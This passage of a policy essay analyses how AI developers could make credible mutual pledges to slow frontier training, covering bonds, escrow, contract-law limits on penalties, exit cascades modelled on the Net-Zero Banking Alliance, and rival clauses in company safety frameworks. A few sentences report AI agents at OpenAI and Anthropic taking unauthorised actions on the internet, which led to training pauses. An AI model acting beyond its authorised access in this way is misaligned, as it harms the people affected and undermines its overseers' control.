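Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that a limit per token would not treat the companies equally. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would reach a fixed limit sooner than an equally capable OpenAI model. A company could propose such a limit in bad faith, to stop its rival first. There is no sign that Pachocki did, since, as Larsen and colleagues note, he named the difficulty of comparing companies as one of the proposal's problems in his essay. Altman also took OpenAI employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

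Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced a training delay or pause that autumn, though either may have held something back without announcing it. Hassabis had at least suggested a body that could coordinate a slowdown, and Google was helping to plan the industry's standards body. There was little from SpaceXAI beyond Musk's endorsement of Amodei's essay. Neither company had offered to pause if others did, so neither could have made such an offer insincerely.

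| Sign | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted in part | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Paused after incidents | No delay announced | No delay announced |
| Worked to make joint restraint achievable | Embedded evaluators, standards talks | Narrower outside assessments, standards talks | METR's one-month pilot, standards talks | Nothing known |
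| Named a date | January, for its own training only | No | No | No |
| Said what would satisfy it | Rivals "verifiably" slowing, with no rivals named | A better way to monitor AI, with no first limit | No | No |
| Accepted a penalty | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown they will give up some weeks of training. But neither has agreed to anything that would harm it if it refused to slow down after a rival met its terms.

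### The stock market objection

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion, the largest stock market debut on record. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day, according to Ortutay. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June for a possible listing in 2027. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026), a digest of press reports, reports that OpenAI's revenue had not grown since September.

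Given these dates, a reader might suspect that Anthropic kept quiet about the delay until it had investors' money, and that OpenAI wanted a limit on the whole industry just as its own growth stalled.

The first suspicion depends partly on when Anthropic made the decision, and Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided". People buying the shares would have wanted to know about a decision made before 19 November, but Anthropic had nothing to hide from them if it decided later. Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September, when doing so might have put investors off, which weakens the suspicion. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, judged the effect on both companies' share sales unclear, and a company trying only to maximise the proceeds would hardly have chosen to alarm customers first. OpenAI put off its listing and did not choose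 when its agents misbehaved.

The jump in Anthropic's share price weakens its defenders' case, because a delay that makes the company money is not much evidence of sincerity. But share prices move for many reasons, and one day's trading does not show that investors liked the delay. If they did, Anthropic had a reason to keep its word for as long as they continued to like it. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice for reasons that outsiders can't easily see.

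Politics could explain the timing as well as money does. Pachocki published his proposal 19 days after the Democrats won the midterm elections, when, as 凤凰网 notes, Congress seemed likely to examine AI companies more closely.

### Why an unlikely offer can still be useful

An offer can give rivals information even if it will probably never take effect. If it has a 50% chance of taking effect, the reluctant company described above refuses, so a signature is good evidence that the signer wants the restraint. At 10%, the reluctant company signs too, and rivals learn little about motives. But they still learn how long a delay the signer has agreed to and whose signatures it requires, so they have specific terms to accept or amend.

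An offer also makes it easier for the next company to agree. Its executives can tell investors that they would not be moving first, and one of the signatures they need is already in place. If three rivals each have an independent 80% chance of signing, the first signature raises the chance that all three will sign from 51% to 64%.

An insincere signer can end up stuck with a pledge that has become more likely to take effect. Suppose the reluctant company signs the pledge that requires ten rivals, when the chance of activation is 11%. Once six of those rivals have signed, the chance rises to 41% and the company's expected cost rises from 0.4 to 1.6. The company would now refuse to sign, but it can't withdraw its signature.

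A pledge can delay regulation even if its conditions are unlikely to be met. A legislator who believes that the companies are about to restrain themselves may put off a law, and an insincere company benefits from the delay. Rivals who suspect a bluff can shorten the delay by trying to meet the condition. OpenAI, for example, could have answered Anthropic's June essay by signing a pledge on the same terms and listing the checks it would allow. Anthropic would then have had to sign, say what was missing, or refuse in public.

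## Bonds, escrow and contractual penalties

A company that posts a bond hands over money or another asset, which it loses if it breaks its pledge. This reduces the temptation to cheat once the pledge is in force.

In the three-company example, company A gets 9 instead of 6 if it races while the others hold back. Suppose A has posted a bond of *F*, and *q* is the chance that it loses the bond if it cheats. In a single round, A does best to hold back if

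*q·F* ≥ 3, or *F* ≥ 3/*q*.

A bond of 3 is enough if the checks catch every breach, but it has to be 12, twice what A earns from a round of joint restraint, if they catch only 25%. Mistaken findings raise the required bond slightly. If *f* is the chance that A forfeits the bond while complying, *F* must be at least 3/(*q* − *f*). The inspections described earlier catch 36% of breaches and wrongly find a compliant company in breach 0.1% of the time, so the bond must be at least about 8.4.

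The bond can be smaller if the companies expect to face the same choice again. Suppose the other companies respond to a proven breach by racing from then on. If A gives each period half the weight of the one before, that response lowers A's payoff by 3, and with a 25% chance of detection a bond of 9 is enough. If A gives each period 0.8 times the weight of the one before, the same chance of detection is enough without a bond, as in the earlier calculation. Bonds are therefore most useful for companies under pressure to get results quickly.

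### A bond for Anthropic

Anthropic is the easiest frontier developer to size a bond for because it has disclosed its finances in a filing for its stock market debut. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. If secretly training through a 90-day restraint raised its revenue by 10% for a year, it would take in about $6.7 billion more. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter to earn $11.6 billion. If computing used the same share of the extra revenue, Anthropic would keep about $3.5 billion of it.

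Estimates based on company valuation are much larger. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). A secret lead that raised that valuation by 1% would be worth $15 billion.

| Assumed gain from cheating | Bond if checks catch every breach | Bond if they catch 25% |
|---|---|---|
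| 10% more revenue for a year, after computing costs | $3.5 billion | $14 billion |
| 1% higher valuation | $15 billion | $60 billion |
| 5% higher valuation | $75 billion | $300 billion |

All three percentages are guesses. I trust the valuation figures more, because a lead in AI might last longer than a year and share prices also reflect later profits.

Anthropic could afford $14 billion. Tully reports that it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, which raised another $81 billion. But it had also signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel, so tying up $60 billion would strain its finances, and it could not afford $300 billion. Better checks would help more than a bigger bond. If they caught 75% of breaches, the bond required would fall from $300 billion to $100 billion.

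No bond is large enough to deter a company that expects to gain more from cheating than everything it owns. A company might expect this if it thought that cheating would win it the whole race.

A fixed sum would also go out of date quickly. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, Anthropic's run rate, meaning its latest revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026. To stay at 10% of the run rate, a bond would have had to grow from about $0.9 billion to $6.5 billion in those seven months. Drafters could instead set the bond as a share of revenue or valuation and require companies to top it up every quarter.

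### What a company could pledge

| Asset | Ease of valuation | Safety | Who loses if the company forfeits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Exact | No danger | The company and its shareholders |
| Shares | Easy if they trade publicly, though news of a breach would move the price | No direct danger | Existing shareholders |
| Computing capacity | Rental prices give a rough value | A rival could use it to train models | The company, and customers whose service slows down |
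| Licences to technology | Hard, since it depends on what rivals already know | Training methods would speed up rivals, but safety tools should not | The company, and the public if the race speeds up |
| Model weights | Hard, and the value drops when better models appear | Nobody can undo a theft or a public release | Mostly the public |

Cash is the best choice on all three counts. It can earn interest in escrow, so the company loses only the difference between that interest and what the cash could have earned elsewhere. If the difference is 10 percentage points a year, locking up $14 billion for 90 days costs about $350 million. Shares would suit a company that needs its cash. At the offer price, $14 billion is slightly less than 1% of Anthropic. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so the signatories would have to agree on a price for them.

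Computing capacity is attractive collateral because losing it would directly slow a cheater down, but much of it belongs to someone else. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It would probably need their consent to pledge that capacity, and Google is also one of the rivals whose signature it would want. Forfeiture would also hurt the 11,900 business customers that each bring Anthropic over $100,000 a year, though they had done nothing wrong.

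Model weights are the worst choice of collateral. An escrow agent holding the weights of several frontier models would be an obvious target for thieves, and giving a cheater's model to its rivals would spread the capabilities the pledge was meant to hold back. A more useful role for a third party could be to lock away the forbidden model once a breach is detected. If that removed 2 of the 3 units A gained by cheating, the bond needed to deter A at a 25% chance of detection would fall from 12 to 10.

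A bank or insurer could also guarantee the payment, so that the company would not have to set the money aside. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A bond should be easier to cover, since its maximum cost is known in advance. The guarantor would have to recover the money from the company afterwards, because otherwise the company would be insured against the consequences of its own cheating.

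### Hostages and deposits

Economists sometimes use the word "hostage" for an asset that backs a promise. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) contrasts commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship, with threats, which one side makes to get ahead of the other. In its best-known example, a king who loves two daughters equally has to send one of them away as a hostage. He should send the plainer one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it, so model weights would make a very poor one, because a rival could use them.

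Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, turn the idea into a procedure for groups. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If anyone refuses, everybody gets a refund and the original game goes ahead. If all pay, each player gets the deposit back only by contributing the agreed amount. Let *a* be what each unit of contribution costs a player, *b* the benefit that the player gets from it, and *c* the agreed contribution. A player who contributes nothing saves (*a* − *b*)*c*, so contributing is the best choice, whatever the others do, if the deposit is larger than

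(*a* − *b*)*c*.

In the three-company example, this is the 3 that a company gains by racing.

It is also stable for nobody to pay a deposit. If the institution keeps a small fee from every deposit, the only two stable outcomes are that everyone pays or no one does. Players also need enough money to cover both the deposit and the contribution. If a player can spend *e* in total, its contribution can be at most *e*/(2*a* − *b*). Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large task into steps and returning the deposit after each, so that the same money can back the next step. Three AI companies could divide a 90-day restraint into 30-day steps and post a third of the bond. But evaluators would then have to catch a breach within 30 days, and a company might gain little from a secret training run until it has a finished model.

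Gerber and Wichardt would also make depositors prove that they had complied. An AI company can't easily prove that it has no secret training run, but it can prove that it has handed over all the records the pledge lists, so the drafters could make the refund depend on that.

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits in the laboratory. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough of them joined, the members chose how much to contribute, and those who kept to the agreement got their deposits back. If too few joined, the deposits were refunded and everyone contributed as they liked. Groups earned nearly the maximum possible when the agreement required every player to join, but deposits were far less effective, and sometimes did harm, when it required only some of them.

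One likely reason is that a deposit binds members while outsiders profit from their restraint. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?*, another experiment, supports this, finding that penalties for breaking an agreement improved compliance only if players also faced penalties for staying out. A bond cannot make up for a quorum that leaves out a serious competitor.

Deposits may help even when they are too small to deter cheating. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that such deposits helped players coordinate, and that the agreements worked well even when players were unsure how much they would gain from cooperating. A $14 billion bond might therefore help even if a company could gain $15 billion by cheating, though a company with that much at stake will calculate more carefully than a player in a laboratory.

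A bonus could help bring in the first deposits. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment in which a sale went through only if enough owners agreed to sell, and owners who held out could earn more. In some sessions, owners who had agreed to sell got a bonus if too few others did. By the second half of those sessions, groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without a bonus. A charity could offer AI companies a similar bonus, giving each a reason to sign even if it expected the others to refuse. But it would also attract insincere signers. Under sealed signing, the reluctant company from the previous section loses 0.35 on average by signing when the pledge has a 10% chance of taking effect. Since the bonus would be paid 90% of the time, any bonus above about 0.39 would persuade that company to sign.

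Deposits can also screen out companies that plan to cheat. *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2026) found that fewer people took out loans when the lender asked for a deposit, but those who did were more likely to repay. A lender benefits when bad borrowers stay away, but an AI pledge may be worthless unless the most reckless company joins, so a deposit that drives that company away could do more harm than good.

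### When a court will enforce the bond

A bond large enough to deter cheating may be too large for a court to enforce. The main American test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1989) quoted its rule that companies may agree on damages in advance if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. New York courts similarly ask whether the sum was in proportion to the probable loss when the parties signed, according to *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in New York*, a memo from the legal research company Alexi.

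The American test is based on the victims' losses, whereas deterrence depends on the cheater's gain. If A cheats in the three-company example, B and C each fall from 6 to 2, a combined loss of 8. A bond of 8 should therefore be defensible, but a bond of 12 might not be. With the bond capped at 8, checks must catch at least 3/8, or 37.5%, of breaches to deter cheating. The inspections described earlier catch 36%, slightly too few.

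Drafters should also avoid writing the multiplier into the contract. Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in Texas* cites a 1991 case in which the Texas Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that multiplied the actual damages, because it was a penalty on its face. A clause that charged a cheater four times its rivals' losses, to offset a 25% chance of detection, could fail for the same reason.

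A party may have to return a deposit even after receiving it. Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes a California case in which the buyer of a $14 million house backed out and the seller sold it to someone else for more. The court held that the seller could not keep the deposit because the seller had lost nothing, even though both sides were sophisticated. If a rival broke the pledge but gained no customers, the other signatories could face the same argument.

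English law gives parties more freedom to deter breaches. In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and then broken a promise not to compete with it. Under the contract, he lost later instalments of the price and had to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The court upheld both terms, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) reports. Lords Neuberger and Sumption held that a sum is a penalty only if it is "out of all proportion" to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. A sum can be meant to deter a breach without being a penalty, and courts should normally trust the judgement of well-advised companies with similar bargaining power.

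The judges relied partly on a case from 1915. Dunlop, a tyre maker, had charged a dealer £5 for every tyre sold below the list price, although one such sale cost Dunlop almost nothing. The House of Lords allowed this because widespread undercutting would have damaged Dunlop's distribution system. AI companies could argue that each has a similar interest in keeping the pledge in force, and that this interest is worth more than the customers a company would lose through one breach.

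English law sets limits too, since forfeiting a deposit or handing over assets can count as a penalty. In a case from Jamaica that the UK Supreme Court discussed, the judges accepted that sellers of land could usually keep a 10% deposit, but refused to let a seller keep one of 25%.

English law also offers a way around the rule against penalties. If a contract allows something for a fee, doing it isn't a breach, so the fee can't be a penalty. The companies could agree that any of them may train a larger model during the restraint if it pays $14 billion. But courts look at a contract's substance as well as its wording, so they might still treat the fee as a penalty, and a company that expected to gain $15 billion could pay and carry on. I would keep the promise instead of replacing it with a fee, and choose English law, with a stated sum for breach and an explanation of how the companies arrived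 at it. None of this will help if competition law makes the pledge void.

### Who could sue, and how quickly

Without a deposit, B or C would have to sue A and prove the breach. They might not want to, especially if they were also cheating. Employees and the public generally could not sue, because they did not sign the contract. The pledge could solve this by making the custodian a party to the contract with its own right to sue.

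The companies can send disputes to the courts of New York or London, or to the arbitration panel described earlier. Arbitration is the better choice if a Chinese developer signs, because more than 170 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards.

Courts are far too slow to be the first resort for a 90-day restraint. Makdessi's contract dated from 2008, an English court first ruled on it in 2012, and the UK Supreme Court gave the final ruling in November 2015. A judge can act much sooner by ordering a company to stop something, but English judges ordinarily refuse to enforce a promise this way if money would be an adequate remedy. A company that wanted to go on training could cite the bond as evidence that money would be adequate.

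With money in escrow, the delay hurts the cheater, because the bank pays out as soon as the panel rules and A has to go to court to get its money back. Gerber and Wichardt note that refusing to return a deposit is much easier than collecting a fine. The recipient should not spend the money until the case is over, so that it can be returned if the company wins its appeal.

### Who gets the money

Paying A's forfeited bond to B and C looks fair, because A's breach harmed them, and it would give them a reason to watch A closely, but it could also leave them better off if A cheats and the evaluators catch it than if A keeps its word. If B and C split a bond of 12, each gets 6 on top of the 2 it earned while A was racing, for a total of 8, compared with 6 if A had kept its word. They might therefore notice early signs of a breach and keep quiet until the evidence was conclusive.

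A payment of 4 each to B and C would only make up for their losses. It would still reward a false accusation, because they lose nothing if A has complied.

Suppose A has posted $14 billion, B and C would each get $7 billion if inspectors confirmed a violation, and inspectors confirm 2% of false accusations. A false accusation by B would then be worth $140 million to B on average, much more than its legal costs. C would gain the same amount without making the accusation. The pledge could require accusers to post a stake that they lose if the accusation is rejected, and about $143 million would cancel B's expected gain. But if B could raise the 2% to 10% by producing misleading evidence, the stake would have to be about $780 million.

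The forfeited money should therefore go to an independent fund for AI safety research, except for the documented costs of the investigation, which should go to rivals. Signatories, their evaluators, the bank and the panel should have no claim on the rest.

This choice carries a legal risk, because an American court may be more likely to treat a payment as a penalty if it does not compensate anyone who signed the contract. That is another reason to prefer English law. If the companies insist on American law, the panel could first pay rivals for losses they can prove and send the rest to the fund. B would then have to show which customers it had lost because of A's secret model, and that would be difficult to show if the model did not exist.

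## What happens when one signatory leaves

A forfeited bond punishes the company that broke the pledge, but the companies that kept it still have to decide whether to go on holding back. In the three-company example, company C can leave in three ways. The payoffs below assume that A and B start racing once they find out that C has left.

| How C leaves | When A and B find out | What C gets |
|---|---|---|
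| Lawful withdrawal with one period's notice | Before C starts racing | 6 during the notice period, then 3 per period |
| Open breach | As soon as C starts racing | Up to 9 in the first period, depending on how fast A and B react, then 3 |
| Hidden breach | When the checks catch C, if they ever do | 9 per period until then, and 3 afterwards |

C should face lighter consequences for withdrawing lawfully than for breaching the pledge. If the consequences of leaving openly were as severe as those of getting caught cheating, C might as well cheat and hope that the checks miss it.

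Once C is racing, A and B get 2 each if both keep holding back and 3 each if both race. One exit therefore ends the pledge, even though A and B would still prefer that all three hold back. If the pledge has a quorum of three, C's withdrawal also formally releases A and B.

### How exits spread

With more signatories, one exit may not end a pledge, but it can start an exit cascade, in which each departure gives the next company a reason to leave. Sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots, strikes and similar behaviour fits this case. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. For a pledge, a company's threshold is the number of exits after which it leaves too.

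Here are two groups of five companies that differ only in B's threshold:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All five |
| B's threshold raised | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Only A |

With the original thresholds, A leaves for reasons of its own, B follows A, C follows the two of them, and so on until nobody is left. If B instead waits for two exits, A still leaves but nobody follows. In general, let *F*(*k*) be the number of companies whose threshold is *k* or lower. The run stops at the smallest *k* for which

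*F*(*k*) = *k*.

With the original thresholds, this first happens at 5. After the change, *F*(1) is 1, so the run stops there.

Four of the five companies are the same in both groups, but an observer who saw only the results might conclude that the first group had never been serious and that the second was firmly committed. The second group is also more fragile than it looks, because companies react to the exits they believe have happened. Suppose that after A leaves, a false report spreads that D is secretly racing. B and C now believe that two companies have gone, so they leave. Those three real exits are enough to make D leave, and then E leaves too.

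### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative, and it had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Each member promised to bring the emissions from its loans and investments to net zero by 2050, set 2030 targets within 18 months of joining, and report on them every year. Membership was voluntary, and a bank that left faced no penalty.

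No bank's promise depended on another's, so the alliance was not a mutual conditional pledge. When Goldman Sachs left, every other member had exactly the same duties as before. The exits spread anyway:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs left |
| 20 December | Wells Fargo left |
| 31 December | Citigroup and Bank of America left |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley left |
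| 7 January | JPMorgan Chase left |
| Second half of January | Canada's six largest banks left |
| March | Several large Japanese banks left |
| April | Members voted to loosen the terms, and Triodos left |
| July and August | HSBC, Barclays and UBS left |
| Late August | The alliance suspended its work and called a vote on its future |
| 3 October | The alliance closed |

American politicians had been pressing the banks for years. In October 2022, attorneys general from 19 states demanded documents about the alliance from six American banks, all of which later left within 32 days of one another. Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules, as Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports. Donald Trump then won the November 2024 presidential election on a promise to drill for more oil and gas.

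In April 2025 the remaining members tried to make the alliance easier to stay in. They dropped the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on global warming, and the new guidance gave banks more flexibility, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). Triodos, a Dutch bank and one of the keenest members, left because the majority had lowered the alliance's climate ambition, according to its chief economist in Stegeman (2025), *Netherlands*. The concession didn't keep HSBC and Barclays, which left a few months later. Loosening the terms can raise a reluctant member's threshold for leaving, but it can also lower a committed member's.

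Most members, more than 100 banks, still belonged to the alliance when it closed. But so many of the largest had left that the rest voted to turn it into published guidance. Counting exits can miss the effect of losing the largest members. In an AI pledge, losing one leading developer could matter more than losing three weaker ones.

### Imitation or shared pressure

Banks might have left because other banks did, or because the same political pressure pushed each of them separately. The American exits look mostly like responses to shared pressure, since all six banks faced the same state officials and the same incoming president and could have reached the same decision without watching one another.

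Barclays is better evidence of imitation. It said it left because most of the global banks had gone and the alliance no longer had the membership to support its plans, which almost states a threshold. The Canadian exits are harder to classify. The banks left within weeks of JPMorgan, but several had large American businesses, so they may have been responding to Washington too.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. Six banks can share a hostile politician's attention, but the last one left faces it alone, so every exit increases the pressure on those who remain. Pressure can also make imitation spread further. In the second group of five companies above, only A leaves. But if a crash in AI shares or a surprise Chinese model lowered the other four companies' thresholds by one, the five thresholds would be 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and all five companies would leave.

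It can also be unclear whether one company's restraint led to another's. In late summer 2026 Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning after OpenAI had done so. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies had found agents taking unauthorised action on the internet, so Anthropic might have paused even if OpenAI had not. OpenAI's example may have made the decision easier, but the pause is weak evidence that one company will slow down because another has.

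### Rival clauses in company safety policies

Three of the biggest American developers already have rules for what to do when a rival is less careful. These rules aren't part of a pledge between companies, but they show how the companies might react if a fellow signatory left.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. The company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

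OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework, but no replacement appears to have come out by early December. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the existing version on 1 September, when it classified Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber abilities. The clause also covers models at that level, so if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI could consider relaxing the ones it had just put on Astra.

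Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar effect, though less explicitly. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This is often true, because someone who can already misuse one model gains little from access to a similar one. But the clause doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce that it has relied on a rival's weak safeguards or to stay safer than that rival. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

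Anthropic's clauses work mostly in the other direction. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July and was still current in December, contains what the company calls "competitor-contingent commitments". Two of them could require a delay, and both concern models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
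- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it can.

These are real commitments that depend on rivals, so they are closer to a conditional pledge than anything in the other two policies. But they depend on how careful or how far behind the rivals are, and the rivals owe nothing in return. A single company can also cause each duty to lapse. If one competitor catches up, the lead is gone, and if one is careless, "all competitors" no longer have strong safety measures. Anthropic separately commits to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards if they cost no more, but that commitment does not require any delay.

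The clauses could trigger one another. Suppose Anthropic has a model that can automate its research and is holding the model back while the company has a clear lead.

1. A developer outside the three releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons, with few safeguards.
2. Google DeepMind is about to release a similar model. It judges that its own model adds little risk, and releases it with lighter safeguards than it had planned.
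3. OpenAI confirms that the world has become more dangerous, announces a change, and lowers its safeguards to just above the outsider's level.
4. Google DeepMind and OpenAI put the staff and computing power they have saved into research, and catch up with Anthropic.
5. Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so its duty to delay ends and it can resume development.

None of these steps is automatic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be allowed, not obliged, to take them, and Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where its commitments did not require it. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer also limits how far safeguards can fall. If everyone followed that rule, safeguards could fall no further than just above those of the least careful developer.

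In Granovetter's terms, however, all three companies have a threshold of one. A mutual conditional pledge could raise it to two by barring signatories from using these clauses while a restraint is in force, unless at least two frontier rivals have dropped their safeguards. The pledge would also need a rule about changes to the policies themselves. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so its rivals might get no warning.

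### Rules for leaving and coming back

A notice period removes the advantage of surprise. If C must hold back for one more period after announcing its exit, it gets 6 and then 3, and never gets the 9. If the notice period is as long as the restraint, say 90 days each, nobody can lawfully leave a restraint that has already begun. The voluntary pauses of 2026 had no such rule. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. It owes its rivals no warning before it resumes releases.

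A company could use lawful withdrawal to escape punishment for a breach. In December 2011, when its emissions were far above its limit, Canada gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Its exit took effect about two weeks before the end of the period in which countries had to meet their targets, and its environment minister said leaving would save about C$14 billion. A pledge should therefore keep a company liable for anything it did before its exit took effect, and keep its bond in escrow until any investigation is over. A long notice period also weakens deterrence, because a company that wants to race immediately can do so only by cheating.

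The notice period could include a cooling-off stage of perhaps 30 days, during which the company can take back its notice without penalty. This would help if C wants to leave because it wrongly suspects A, since the evaluators could use the time to inspect A. But C could also threaten to leave whenever it wanted easier terms, and the bankers' experience in April 2025 suggests that granting such terms may not keep the group together. A company that takes back its notice should have to start a new notice period if it later decides to leave. Otherwise it could try what North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, suspended the announcement one day before the three months' notice ran out, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day.

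After a breach, the others could suspend the pledge for a fixed time instead of ending it. They would all race during the suspension and then hold back again under the same signatures. This makes a mistaken finding less costly, but it also gives a cheater less to fear. With the payoffs from the earlier detection example, three-month periods and a weight of 0.8 on the next period, the checks must catch the following share of breaches to deter A:

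| Length of suspension | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Three months | Even 100% is too low |
| Six months | 69% |
| One year | 42% |
| Two years | 30% |
| Permanent | 25% |

The inspections described earlier catch 36% of breaches, so deterring a breach would take a suspension of about 18 months. That is a very long time in AI, and the companies might have nothing left to save by then. A six-month suspension would be easier to survive, but it would be a sufficient deterrent only with much better inspections.

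The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended all its activities in January 2025, shortly after its biggest member, BlackRock, left, according to ESG Dive (2025). By contrast, the banks' alliance lost members for almost nine months before it suspended its work. The asset managers' group survived, but Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that it stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050. An AI pledge could avoid that result by stating in advance that the original terms resume when the suspension ends, though signatories that disliked those terms might then leave.

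For a small breach, such as one week of forbidden training, even a six-month suspension seems excessive. The others could instead get the right to train for the same length of time. That would not deter anyone, because the punishment comes later than the gain and sometimes doesn't come at all. With a 36% detection rate and the same weight of 0.8 on the future, the response has to be at least 1/(0.36 × 0.8), or about 3.5, times as long as the breach. A one-week breach would therefore let each of the others train for about three and a half weeks. The panel would have to measure the size of each breach, and companies might commit many small ones in the hope that nobody would bother with them. Forfeiting part of a bond would punish a small breach without adding to the race.

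Drafters could also set a lower quorum for continuing a pledge than for starting it. A pledge that needed three signatures to begin could then continue with two. Like a starting quorum of two, this helps only if two companies that hold back do better than they would in an all-out race, as in the earlier variant where they get 4 each. In that case, the cascade stops after one exit.

But C now gets 9 while A and B continue, so the rule that stops the cascade also gives C a reason to leave first. If *s* is C's estimate of the chance that A and B will continue without it, leaving is worth 9*s* + 3(1 − *s*) per period, compared with 6 for staying, so C leaves if *s* is above one half. If the pledge commits A and B in advance to continue, *s* is close to 1. It would be better to release A and B when C leaves and give them 14 days to decide whether to renew the pledge as a pair, because C then can't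 be sure that they will. A bond payable on exit would deter C more reliably.

A company that leaves should be able to return, especially if it left under pressure that has since eased. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in November 2020, and no other country followed. The United States rejoined in February 2021, within weeks of a change of president, and left again in January 2026. Easy re-entry brought back a major emitter, but it also made leaving look less final.

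Free re-entry would encourage AI companies to take turns racing. If A and B kept holding back, C could leave, get 9 for one period, and rejoin for 6, gaining 3 each time. A re-entry fee would have to be at least 3.75 to cancel that gain, because C would pay it a period later and so discount it. If C's exit had instead set off a race, returning would restore joint restraint and raise C's payoff from 3 to 6 per period. C would earn back the fee within two periods, so the fee should not deter it from returning. C should also be barred from using any model it trained while outside until A and B have had as much time to train their own.

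## Whether the pledges could hold without a government

Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes coordination so hard.

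Rivals can sometimes enforce an agreement themselves, because a company that cheats today has to deal with the same rivals tomorrow. For AI companies, this argument has five premises:

1. The companies face the same choice again and again.
2. They care enough about later rounds.
3. They find out when one of them cheats.
4. They would really respond by racing.
5. No company outside the pledge can take the market while they hold back.

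### What repetition changes

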